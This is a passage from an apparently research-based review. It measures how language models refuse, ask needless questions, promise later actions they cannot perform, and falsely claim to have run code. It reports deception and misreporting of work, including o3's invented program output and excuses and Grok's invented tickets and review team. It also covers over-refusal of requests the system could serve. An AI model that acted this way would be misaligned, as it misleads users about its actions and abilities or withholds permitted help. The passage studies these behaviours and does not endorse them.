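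Controlled experiments give firmer evidence that a few hundred examples can determine the form of a model's refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but varied the refusals. Some versions included a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" at the beginning, middle or end, while another gave only the reason for refusing. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on refusals that included such a sentence apologized and refused. A model trained on reasons alone replied that it was "highly illegal and dangerous", without explicitly refusing.

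The form of the training refusals also affected which requests the models refused. Kim and Kim tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% when its training refusals began with the refusal sentence, 60% when they ended with it, and 71% when they gave only reasons. All three versions still complied with only 2% to 6% of harmful requests. Giving only reasons is also the most common form of refusal in Rossi and colleagues' recordings.

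Politeness did not explain the improvement. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions. They argue that a fixed opening teaches a model to connect refusal with alarming words instead of what the user means. They tested this by adding the refusal sentence only to training examples containing one alarming word, such as "shoot". The model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word, 72% instead of 88%. But the effect was less specific than they suggest, because the model also answered fewer harmless questions about money, 42% instead of 60%, whichever of the other words they chose.

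In their study of people, Kendrick and Torreira could code the decision to refuse separately from the format of the refusal. In these small models, training on the format also changed the decision. A developer who trains a model to phrase refusals better therefore needs to check which requests it now declines.

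## Asking the user a question in place of admitting a limit

A model could also delay saying no by asking a question, as Karen did when Vicky invited her over. The closest evidence on this comes from tests of whether models ask questions when they would help and not otherwise.

### ConfuseBench

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConfuseBench, a test built from questions that a model gets wrong for one of three known reasons: it lacks the right documents, the question is ambiguous, or the model isn't capable enough. The questions came from five existing datasets covering general knowledge, expert and technical advice, and the use of software tools.

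To find failures of ability, the researchers gave a model a question along with documents that contained the answer. If it got the answer wrong, they attributed the failure to its ability. If it got the answer right, they removed some documents at random, added others, and attributed any new failure to the missing documents. One dataset, AmbigQA, already contained ambiguous questions. For the other four, GPT-4o made clear questions ambiguous, for instance by deleting descriptive words or key details. The researchers kept such a question only if the model failed it and then succeeded once it had the clarification.

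The test has 250 cases of missing documents, 250 of ambiguity and 150 of limited ability. Because models differ in ability, the researchers excluded any case that the model being tested could already answer. For each remaining case, the model had to choose between searching for more documents, asking the user (played by GPT-4o) and reasoning step by step. Each remedy suits one of the three causes, so the choice shows which cause the model identified.

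In the table, recall is the share of cases with a given cause in which the model chose the matching remedy. Precision is the share of all the model's choices of that remedy that were correct.

| Model | Missing documents (precision / recall) | Ambiguity (precision / recall) | Limited ability (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 19% | 41% / 76% | 28% / 20% |
| Llama-3-70B | 30% / 12% | 39% / 97% | 22% / 2% |
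| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% / 10% | 39% / 94% | 31% / 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% / 12% | 41% / 85% | 33% / 14% |

Llama-3-70B asked the user in 97% of ambiguous cases, with a precision of 39%. A model that always asked would score 100%, with a precision of 38%, because 38% of the test cases were ambiguous. The models' scores imply that Llama asked in roughly 96% of all cases and GPT-4o in roughly 71%. Neither model's decision to ask was a good indicator of whether the question was ambiguous.

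The paper reports that GPT-4o chose the right remedy in 49% of cases, but the recall figures it gives for the model imply about 41%. Even 49% is only 11 percentage points better than always asking. The best of the six models, Qwen2.5-72B, was right in 55% of cases.

Liu and colleagues compare the low scores for limited ability to overconfidence, and write that models attribute their own failures to the question or the documents. A less damning explanation is that a model that misreads a document usually has no sign that it has done so, and if it could tell where its reasoning went wrong, it might not have failed. The test also gave models no way to admit a limit, because "I can't answer this" was not an option and "Reason step by step" is another attempt at the task. The 2% and 20% scores therefore show how rarely these models chose to think longer, and don't measure how often they would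 hide an inability.

### A clear question about "Lost Boy"

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks when the song "Lost Boy" by Troye Sivan came out, but the documents supplied to the model are about a song of the same name by Ruth B. The model replies with a needless question, since the user has already named the artist: "Are you asking about 'Lost Boy' by Troye Sivan or by Ruth B?"

The user had already named the singer, so the request was clear and the model had the wrong documents. It should have searched again. Instead, it asked a question that invited the user to switch to the song in the documents, which would replace a request it couldn't fulfill with one it could. Jim really did have several guns when he asked "What gun", but the only doubt about the singer came from the model's own search results. The model could have told the user what was wrong by saying "I only found documents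 about Ruth B's song".

### Models that could simply answer

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models rarely ask clarifying questions, which suggests that they don't often use questions to avoid admitting a limit. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They gave each question to ten models twice, once to answer and once to judge whether it was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then checked whether the answers contained a clarifying question.

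The figures below are for runs without supporting documents.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
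| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4o identified four in five ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but it asked for clarification on only three of the 575 and almost never declined to answer. When the researchers added documents, it asked no questions.

The judge's labels don't match its own definitions. Under those definitions, about 99% of GPT-4o's replies to ambiguous questions should have counted only as answers, but the judge labeled 92.5% that way. Even if all the replies that make up the difference had contained a question, GPT-4o would have asked one in fewer than 8% of cases.

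The paper gives weaker evidence for the "knowing" in its title than for the "not showing". GPT-4o also called 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. A model that judges almost every question ambiguous can't use that judgment to decide when to ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

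### Why the two results are compatible

Both studies tested GPT-4o on questions drawn from AmbigQA, but gave it different tasks. Liu and colleagues removed the questions it could answer and made it choose a remedy for the rest. Su and Cardie prompted it for an answer, and it could either ask the user a question first or guess. Its guesses at ambiguous questions were right about half the time.

In both studies, when GPT-4o had to diagnose the problem with a question, it tended to call the question ambiguous, whether or not it was. This tendency almost disappeared in its ordinary replies, where it usually gave an answer even when it lacked the knowledge to do so. ConfuseBench is therefore weak evidence that models ask users questions to avoid admitting a limit.

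These results may not hold for current models. The six models in ConfuseBench date from 2023 and 2024. Su and Cardie's paper appeared in May 2026, but the newest model in its main comparison is GPT-4.1, from 2025. Both studies also focus more on questions of fact and knowledge than on tasks such as changing a booking.

### What human builders ask

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) compared models with people using 100 recorded text conversations from a version of the building game Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see a target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder, who can't see it and has to place the blocks. The researchers stopped the conversations at selected points and had several models reply as the builder.

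In one conversation, the architect tells the builder to place a block on each side of "the previous one", which could mean either of two blocks. The human builder picks one and starts building. After the architect says "not the one you just placed", the builder fixes the mistake and asks "like that?" The model's first response is a question about which block the architect meant.

The human builders almost never asked about ambiguous references. Experts had marked 40 references in the conversations as ambiguous, and only one was followed by a player's question that was even loosely related to it. Players did ask other questions, including 182 requests for clarification, mostly about details the architect had left out, such as "how should they be oriented", and 218 questions to confirm something, often after placing the blocks. The models never asked questions to confirm something. For the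 16 ambiguous references to things in the block world, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question five times, while the human builders never did.

The models asked questions partly because of how the researchers set up the task. The researchers told the models that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear, and required a reply format with a slot for one, which the human players did not have. Madge and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models ask more questions. Prompting Llama 2 to think step by step raised its total from 276 to as many as 327, but Llama 3.2, which they class as a reasoning model, asked 278.

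A builder who guesses wrong loses only a few seconds moving blocks, so it makes sense to build first and check afterwards. That would be a bad habit for an assistant that cancels hotel bookings. The builders could do nearly everything the architects wanted, so this study doesn't show how often people ask a question before refusing.

### Needless confirmations in ChatGPT

More recent figures come from real conversations with ChatGPT. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours OpenAI measures. It credits a December 2025 OpenAI blog post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, in which Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll reported finding the behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

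Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later reported rates for two newer models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They call the behaviour "confirmation hacking" and define it as seeking "needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task". GPT-5.2 did this in 45 of every 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 in 17.6.

The researchers had also predicted GPT-5.4's rate. They took past conversations with GPT-5.2, replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.4, and had another model grade the results. They forecast a rate of 22.6 per 100,000, which was somewhat high, but they correctly predicted a fall. The grader could read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply, which helps to determine why a model asked a question. The rates exclude business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, where missing access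 may be a more common problem.

The rate of one in 5,700 is a share of all replies, and in most of those conversations the model could presumably do what the user wanted. Stalling could still be common when a model can't serve a request, but the researchers don't report how many such requests there were. Their definition also seems to describe a model that could have completed the task but asked a question instead, which wastes the user's time but doesn't hide an inability.

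Williams and colleagues found that, in the same traffic, GPT-5.4 misrepresented work as complete in 259 of every 100,000 replies, about 15 times as often as it asked for a needless confirmation.

Reducing needless questions may also reduce useful ones. In tests on health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less background than GPT-5.2. This made its answers more precise when the user had already said enough, but the model did worse when important information might be missing. The two models did equally well on a test of whether they ask for confirmation before certain computer actions, such as payments. In that test, the developer's instructions specify when to ask, so the model doesn't have to decide for itself.

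Later models seem to be moving further towards acting without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that "asks for less guidance" than its predecessors. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though it did so rarely.

### Telling a needed question from a stalling one

Liu and colleagues offer a useful starting point in their definitions of the three causes of failure. They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is higher when more answers remain plausible. In their notation, *y* is the answer, *x* the user's question, *d* the relevant documents, *c* the user's clarification, θ the actual model and θ* an ideal one:

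- Limited ability is H(*y* | *x*, *d*, *c*, θ), the uncertainty left when the actual model has both the documents and the clarification.
- Missing documents is H(*y* | *x*, *c*, θ*), the uncertainty left when even an ideal model has the clarification but no documents.
- Ambiguity is H(*y* | *x*, *d*, θ*), the uncertainty left when an ideal model has the documents but no clarification.

A clarifying question can obtain only *c*. The definition of limited ability already includes *c*, so clarification from the user can't reduce that kind of uncertainty. It also can't reduce uncertainty caused by missing documents, unless the user has them and can paste them in.

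In the researchers' practical test, the model writes the question it would ask, and they give it a made-up answer and tell it to produce a different one. If the question is "Which city are you referring to?" and the made-up answer is New York, the model can easily suggest London, so it should ask the user. If the question has a single factual answer, the model tends to repeat the made-up one, which suggests that it should search instead. If the model has only reworded the user's question, it probably needs more reasoning. With this method, GPT-4o chose the right remedy in 61% of cases, up from 49%, and Llama-3-70B in 55%, up from 41%.

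The test wouldn't catch the chatbot that can't make calls but asks what name the restaurant booking is under, because many names are possible and the question looks like a proper one. A better rule would also include what the system can do. A question is needed if the user could plausibly give different answers, those answers would change what the system does, and at least one would let it do what the user originally wanted. The question is stalling if the system can't serve the request whatever the user answers, and the model doesn't say so.

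The words "originally wanted" matter for "Lost Boy" because, if the user answered "Ruth B", the model could give a release date, but for the wrong song. By the same rule, "I can't make calls, but what name is the booking under, so that I can draft a message for you?" is not stalling, because the user learns about the limit before answering.

Under this rule, a question is reasonable if a possible answer would change what the assistant does next, whatever the user actually says. Nearly everyone will answer "yes" to "Shall I go ahead?" before a large payment, but the question is still needed because a "no" would stop the payment. An assistant may also ask which restaurant the user means and then discover that the restaurant only accepts changes by phone. The question was still reasonable if the user could have named another restaurant that would have let the assistant make the change online.

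A researcher could test whether a model asks questions instead of admitting a limit by sending the same requests to two versions of a system, one with a working phone tool and one without, and answering any questions the model asks. The version with the tool should then make the call, which the researcher could confirm in the system's log. Any question from the other version that doesn't mention the missing tool counts as a stalling question. If the model asks the same questions equally often in both versions, it is probably ignoring the missing tool and starting the task as usual. If it asks them more often without the tool, that would be better evidence that it uses questions to avoid saying no.

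## Promising to do later what cannot be done

A user who gets a needless question at least knows that the task is unfinished. A promise can do more harm, because the user may stop thinking about the task. If a chatbot answers a request for a rent reminder with "I'll remind you tomorrow", the user may not set an alarm, and nothing will start the chatbot running again in the morning. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such promises.

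They count these empty commitments as failures, along with false action claims, such as "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" when the model set no reminder. They also count unanchored promises, which the system could keep if the model made the necessary tool call, but it hasn't. For example, a chatbot with a reminder tool might say "I'll remind you at 9 am" and never use the tool.

A promise can be empty because the system won't be running at the right time, because it lacks the means ("I'll email you the summary", with no email tool), or because keeping the promise depends on people the system can't reach ("A colleague will call you back"). Tang and colleagues don't count offers, or promises such as "once you send the file, I'll review it", because the model runs again when the user writes.

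When a person breaks a promise, others usually find out later. But anyone who knows which tools a system has can recognize a promise the model can't keep as soon as the model makes it, so the researchers could grade single replies without waiting to see whether the model followed through.

### The requests and the setups

The benchmark has 293 requests for something to happen later. Of these, 93 ask for reminders. The rest ask the model to watch for an event, have someone contact the user, send something later, or remember a fact, such as a shellfish allergy, for the next conversation, with about 50 requests of each kind. The researchers gave every request to each model in five setups.

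| Setup | What the model can do | Requests it can fully serve |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Write a reply | None |
| Basic tools | Check the time, calculate, search documents | None |
| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus reminders and scheduled tasks | Reminders, watching for events, later delivery |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes that last between conversations | Remembering facts |
| Tickets | Basic tools, plus passing cases to a human team | Callbacks |

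Each setup came in two versions. In one, the model saw a short description of its role, the current time and its tools, but nothing about what happens after its reply. Tang and colleagues say developers usually configure models this way. In the other version, they added a paragraph of facts. When the model had no tools, they told it that it runs only when the user sends a message, can't act between messages, doesn't remember past conversations and can't contact anyone. The paragraph included no advice on how to reply.

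The model played either a general assistant or a support agent for an energy company. The figures below are for the general assistant unless otherwise noted.

### Results without tools

Tang and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for many companies to run themselves. When the models had no tools and weren't told so, 45.9% of their replies failed: 37.2% of all replies were empty commitments and 8.7% were false action claims. Another 41.2% were what the researchers call deferrals, in which the model declined or told the user how to get the result without it.

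| Model | Fails, nothing stated | Defers, nothing stated | Fails, facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38.2% | 55.6% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 25.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.5% | 53.6% | 23.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 59.7% | 30.4% | 24.6% |
| All four | 45.9% | 41.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.4% | 81.6% | 1.7% |

The 45.9% is probably too high. The automatic checker used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to pick out promises without seeing which tools the model had, then applied fixed rules to determine whether the model could keep them. Two people also labelled 300 of the small models' replies. The checker caught 92% of the failures they found, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their labels. Its typical mistake was to treat an honest refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. Tang and colleagues subtract the estimated false alarms, add nothing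 for failures the checker missed, and arrive at a lower bound of 31.5%. For the best of the four models, the lower bound is 24.3%.

The failure rate also leaves out some misleading replies. About 23% of Llama's replies were neither failures nor deferrals, and most of these consisted only of a question, such as what time the user wanted a reminder. Llama had no tools, so it could not set a reminder whatever the user answered. Such questions count as stalling under the previous section's rule, though they may have come from a mistaken assumption that Llama could set reminders.

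GPT-6.1 Sol did much better. It failed in 4.4% of replies with no tools and nothing stated, and it made no false action claims in any setup. When it had a scheduler, it often asked the user a question before acting, which is reasonable when it can set a reminder after the user answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide to the model's successor, describes a similar tendency to propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear.

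The comparison with the small models is not controlled. GPT-6.1 Sol ran with different settings and graded its own replies, and the human labels cover only the other four models. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 4.4% and 45.9%.

### How often users meet these promises

With no tools and nothing stated, and with both roles combined, about seven in ten of the small models' failures came from requests that the researchers wrote from templates. These made up 153 of the 293 requests. Another 114 came from a collection of voice-assistant commands and 26 from a customer-support collection. The models failed on 51.7% of the templated requests, 26.2% of the voice commands and 12.0% of the support requests.

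The templates weren't necessarily worded unfairly, since they supplied nearly all the requests to remember a fact or send something later, which drew the most promises. All the reminder requests came from existing collections, and the models still failed on 28% of them. But the overall rate depends heavily on how many requests of each type the researchers included, so it doesn't estimate how often a typical user will get an empty promise.

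Tang and colleagues also searched two large collections of real chatbot conversations for suitable requests, but none passed their review. People at the time mostly asked chatbots to write things. The researchers then checked a sample of about 49,000 replies from 2023 and 2024, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without tools. The checker flagged 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, but people confirmed only 7 of the 49 they reviewed. Many of the others were promises inside stories or emails that the user had asked for. Correcting for these false positives lowers the rate to about 0.4 per 1,000.

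Requests for work to be done later are probably more common now that companies sell assistants that can do it, but these figures don't measure any increase. Complaints show that such promises still occur, but not how often. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a user with memory problems describes realizing weeks later that promised work had never arrived.

A longer case, involving the chatbot Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, appears in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collected reports of deceptive AI behaviour that users had posted on X. One user had been submitting edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, through conversations with Grok. Over several months, Grok invented ticket numbers, a human review team and waiting times of 48 to 72 hours. The user wrote about having been tricked in a post quoted by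 Common Dreams (2026).

Grok's replies combined false action claims with promises on behalf of other people. Such promises depend partly on the model's role. In the benchmark's setup without tools, they made up 1.3% of the small models' promises when the models acted as general assistants and 27.3% when they acted as support agents. Overall, though, the models failed less often as support agents, in 30.6% of replies.

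### Telling the models the facts

A model may promise a reminder because it lacks information about what happens after its reply. A user of the code editor Cursor described what may be a similar case in a 2025 bug report, *GPT 5 responds with report back when done*. GPT-5 would say it had started a task and would report back, and then the thread would end. The user guessed that the model was trying to use a feature that existed only in OpenAI's own interface.

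Adding the paragraph of facts tests this explanation. When the small models had no tools, the addition reduced their failures from 45.9% to 25.0% and raised deferrals from 41.2% to 63.8%. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so ignorance of the runtime could explain about 21 percentage points of the 46% failure rate. It may explain fewer, because the paragraph might also have reminded the models of limits they already knew about.

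Part of the remaining 25% is grading error. If 69% of the flagged replies were real failures, as before, the true rate would be about 17%. It might be even lower, because the checker sometimes flags honest refusals and the paragraph produced more of them.

The type of request offers another clue. These are the small models' failure rates with no tools, for both roles combined.

| What the user wants | Nothing stated | Facts stated |
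|---|---|---|
| Remember a fact for next time | 82% | 56% |
| Send something later | 47% | 18% |
| Set a reminder | 28% | 11% |
| Have someone call back | 24% | 16% |
| Watch for an event | 19% | 7% |

Requests to remember a fact make up 17% of the benchmark but nearly half of the failures that remained after the models received the paragraph of facts. That paragraph stated that the models don't remember past conversations, and they still failed on more than half of these requests.

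One reason models say "I'll remember that" may be that it is partly true. A model can use the fact for the rest of the conversation, and may not distinguish this from remembering it next week. The phrase is also a natural reply in human writing, where the speaker needs no special equipment to keep the promise. By contrast, models seem to have learned to say "I can't set alarms."

Models pick up human phrases that don't fit a machine's situation. In *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022), people were asked whether a machine could truthfully say sentences from collections of dialogue. They judged about 20% of the Reddit sentences impossible for a machine, but almost none of those from a collection of task-oriented conversations such as bookings. Such phrases are therefore common in some human text, but the study doesn't show that they caused the failures in the benchmark.

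A model may also have the relevant fact but not use it in its reply. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) describes a related weakness in models with tools. Open models tended to call a tool just because it was available, while proprietary models more often avoided calling it when they didn't need it. If small models respond mainly to familiar patterns, a request to remember something could trigger "I'll remember" whatever the prompt says about memory.

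### Three remedies and their costs

Adding the facts is the simplest of three remedies that Tang and colleagues tried. The second is a "capability card", which combines the facts with instructions to call the right tool immediately if the model has one, never to promise a later action it hasn't arranged, and to say plainly when it can't do something. The third runs the checker on each finished reply. If the checker flags a failure, the same model rewrites the reply to remove the false promise or claim.

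A model could avoid every empty commitment by declining everything, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, or how often a model declined requests the system could serve. The table gives their results for the small models, with the last two rows calculated from the changes they report.

| Remedy | Fails, no tools | Fails, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
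| Facts stated | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

The results with the card show that most of the failures left after stating the facts were avoidable. The models could decline when told to, but the facts alone were often not enough to make them do it. Even with the card, which specifically forbade the promise "I'll remember this next time", models without tools failed on 28% of requests to remember something, with both roles combined.

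When models had a scheduler, the card more than doubled over-refusal, because the models declined to set reminders that they could have set. Developers whose assistants have no tools don't face this problem, since there is nothing the assistant could wrongly decline.

With a scheduler, stating the facts made almost no difference to the overall failure rate. Tang and colleagues write that it didn't reduce failures on the requests a scheduler can't serve, but their figures show a drop from 62% to 50% on requests to remember facts. Small increases elsewhere offset this drop. For example, failures on requests to watch for an event rose from 6% to 9%, even though the scheduler could handle those.

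Checking and rewriting gave the lowest failure rates. It increased over-refusal only slightly when the model had a scheduler, but by 5 percentage points when it had the memory tool. The results somewhat overstate how well this remedy works, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and graded the new versions. Any failure it missed the first time stayed in the reply, and it probably missed that failure again in the final count. The method also requires checking every reply, and the models had to rewrite 29% of them.

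None of the remedies reliably got models to use the tools they had. Before any remedy, 7.6% of the promises that needed a scheduler call were unanchored, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for details. Rewriting the reply removes such a promise but doesn't make the missing call, so the user gets an honest reply but no reminder. Tang and colleagues didn't test letting the model make the call at that point instead.

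Their measure of tool use is also generous, because it checks whether the model called a suitable type of tool but not how the model used it. With the memory tool, Llama saved a note in 62.8% of its replies, though only 17% of the requests were about remembering facts. Llama must have saved most of those notes in response to requests for something else, such as a reminder, which a saved note can't deliver.

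### A promise compared with a delayed no

An empty promise delays bad news, as Bea's "well" did when she turned down Rose's coffee. But the "well" gave Rose some warning, and she heard the refusal by the end of Bea's answer. A user who is told "I'll remind you tomorrow" gets no warning and may find out that no reminder was set only when the rent is late.

In *The social and moral work of modal constructions in granting remote requests*, Steensig and Heinemann studied how Danish speakers agree to do something later. A person can grant an immediate request, such as passing the salt, by doing it. For a later action, the preferred response is a full clause that commits the speaker to doing it. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is therefore worded as an acceptance, and is what someone would normally say if they meant to help.

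People sometimes use promises to refuse. CARLA's *Refusals*, a teaching page from a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, reproduces a list of refusal strategies that Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz published in 1990. The list includes "I'll do it next time", "I'll think about it" and acceptances that function as refusals. But these usually contain some sign of the refusal, unlike a promise to send a reminder at 9 am. "Next time" implies not this time, and the list describes the acceptances as vague or unenthusiastic.

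"I'll get back to you" is a closer match, since people use it both to promise an answer and to avoid giving one. Tang and colleagues had their checker record whether each promise named a time, but they break down their results by why promises fail, not by how vague they are. The overall rate therefore can't show how many promises resemble a human brush-off.

Better evidence comes from telling the models that they couldn't do the task, which reduced the share of the small models' replies containing a promise from 39.5% to 21.7%. If the models had been using promises to avoid saying no, being told this should have given them more reason to promise. The drop suggests that many of the original promises were mistaken acceptances by models that behaved as if they could help.

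The remaining promises are harder to interpret because the models made them despite having the facts. A researcher could check whether these were vaguer than the promises models made without the facts or with a working scheduler. If "I'll remind you at 9 am" tended to become "I'll get back to you" once a model knew it couldn't send a reminder, the promises would resemble human refusals much more closely.

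## Invented explanations in the o3 transcripts

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long private reasoning before each reply. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no way of running any, and then defended the claim with invented details when asked how it had done the work.

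These results are now historical, since the o3 that OpenAI released could use Python and a web browser and is no longer in production. But the transcripts are still unusually useful because the testers kept asking questions after the first false claim.

### How Transluce tested the model

o3's claims that it had run programs were easy to grade because Transluce gave it no code tool. Every such claim was false, whatever output o3 displayed.

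Human testers held some of the conversations, but automated investigators held many more. These investigators are language models that talk to the model under test and adapt their questions to its replies. Transluce instructed them to draw out false claims about actions. Together, the two methods produced more than 1,000 conversations. The researchers went through them with Docent, a Transluce tool that uses a language model to search transcripts for a behaviour and group similar cases.

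### The lost prime number

One tester asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a large number and, when the tester questioned the answer, replied that the statistical evidence that it was prime was overwhelming. Mathematicians use evidence of this kind. In the common Miller–Rabin test, a number that isn't prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is below one in a trillion.

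When pressed further, o3 said it had checked the number with SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. It displayed supposed program output, including timings, but no program had run.

The number was divisible by 3. SymPy looks for small divisors first, so a real check would have rejected it at once. o3 now accepted that the number in the chat was wrong, but blamed a typing error. It maintained that it had generated a real prime and lost it through a clipboard fault. It said the original was gone because it had since closed the interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

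o3 gave up only the part of its story that the tester could disprove. Anyone can test for divisibility by 3 by adding up the digits, but nobody can inspect an interpreter that has closed. The typing error is also a plausible explanation on its face. If a person copied a large prime by hand and got one digit wrong, the result would be divisible by 3 roughly a third of the time. Only the missing code tool rules the story out, and an ordinary user might not know that it was missing.

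### What the counts can support

In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed that it had run code on its own laptop, "outside of ChatGPT", and had copied the results into its answer. Transluce also counted 352 instances of o3 making up detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. Other clusters contain excuses for wrong results and admissions that o3 made only after repeated questioning.

These counts can't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the investigators were looking for it and steered the conversations towards it. Their questions could also have shaped the details, since asking which computer ran the code invites o3 to name one. The amount of questioning before an admission depends partly on how soon the investigator asked directly whether o3 had a code tool. The two figures also use different units, and a single transcript could count towards both.

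The counts do show that o3's claim about a laptop wasn't a one-off. o3 could have answered any of these questions by saying it had no code tool, but in dozens of separate conversations it described a computer instead. Comparisons between models are more informative than the raw counts, provided that the models face similar pressure. Transluce also found false claims about running code in o1 and o3-mini, and found more of them in OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models than in its GPT models. It offered several hypotheses about how training might explain the difference.

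Models also make such claims when nobody is trying to elicit them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines users' conversations with a chatbot and cites four in which the model presented invented output as the result of running code. In two others, it claimed to have visited a web page. Some users confronted the model about inventions like these, while others didn't comment on them.

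The same paper describes replies that are harder to classify. When asked what a few lines of code would produce, the model often gave an answer without explaining how it reached it. The answer could well be right, and the model hadn't claimed to run the code, but a user could easily assume it had. o3's number alone would have been a mathematical mistake, but describing a check made the reply a false claim about what it had done.

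### Later models without the tools they need

OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on GPT-5 that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, and cited Transluce's study. The company tested o3 and GPT-5 on tasks that lacked something essential. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as no network access. Others required a browsing tool that returned errors, or asked about a missing image. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 during training for admitting that it couldn't complete tasks like these, so the tests measure its performance on the kind of task it was trained on.

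A later report from OpenAI gives results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models in the table are the versions that reason before replying.

| Replies rated deceptive | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
| Ordinary or near-ordinary traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

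The safest comparisons are between o3 and GPT-5, and between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI may have changed the tests between reports. GPT-5 did far better than o3 on all four measures. GPT-5.2 was much less deceptive than GPT-5.1 in real traffic, but worse on impossible coding tasks and missing images.

The higher figure for missing images comes from prompts with strict instructions about answer format, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows them can't say that it doesn't see an image. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose from 34% to 54% on more lenient prompts. Some of the coding failures were less serious than the label suggests. When the task didn't match the code it was working on, GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing project from scratch, which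 OpenAI regards as a good-faith attempt.

For the traffic figures, a separate monitoring model read each model's private reasoning and flagged deception. Deception here includes invented citations and overconfident answers as well as false reports about tools, so 4.8% is not the share of o3's replies that contained a false action claim. In OpenAI's validation for the GPT-5 report, 81% of the conversations the monitor flagged were deceptive, but that figure comes from an internal test set. Deception is probably rarer in real traffic, so a larger share of the flags there could be false alarms.

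A year after the o3 study, Anthropic reported a test closer to Transluce's setup. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the company gave models requests that needed a capability they didn't have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result, such as output from a database or command line. Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

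OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement between the company's 2026 models. On coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, including false reports of completed actions and of access to tools, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. These ratios don't show how often Astra still fails, since a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

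Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. It was also more willing than recent Claude models to say something it knew was false when a developer instructed it to and the harm seemed low. A model can therefore get better at admitting that it lacks a tool while becoming less honest in another way.

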